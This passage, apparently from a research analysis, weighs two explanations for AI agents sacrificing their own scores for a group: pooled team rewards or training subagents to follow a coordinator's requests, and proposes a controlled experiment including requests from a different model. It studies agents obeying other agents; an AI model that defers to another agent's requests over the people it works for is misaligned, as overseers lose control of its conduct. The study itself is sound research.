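The two explanations can also overlap. If a developer rewards a subagent for the whole team's success, the subagent's reward is pooled, even if it learns only to follow the coordinator. Training would have rewarded the kind of sacrifice seen in July only if the agents also had separate scores they could give up.

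Subagent training currently seems the more likely explanation, because OpenAI connects the behaviour to multi-agent training and its agents often responded to direct requests. An experiment could test this by giving agents separate scores and changing one thing at a time. If agents' sacrifices depend on how much the group gains, even when nobody asks them to make any, this would point to pooled rewards. If agents make the same sacrifice for a tiny group gain whenever another agent tells them to, instruction-following would be the better explanation. Neither explanation requires an agent to know that the others are its copies, so the experiment should also include requests from a different model.
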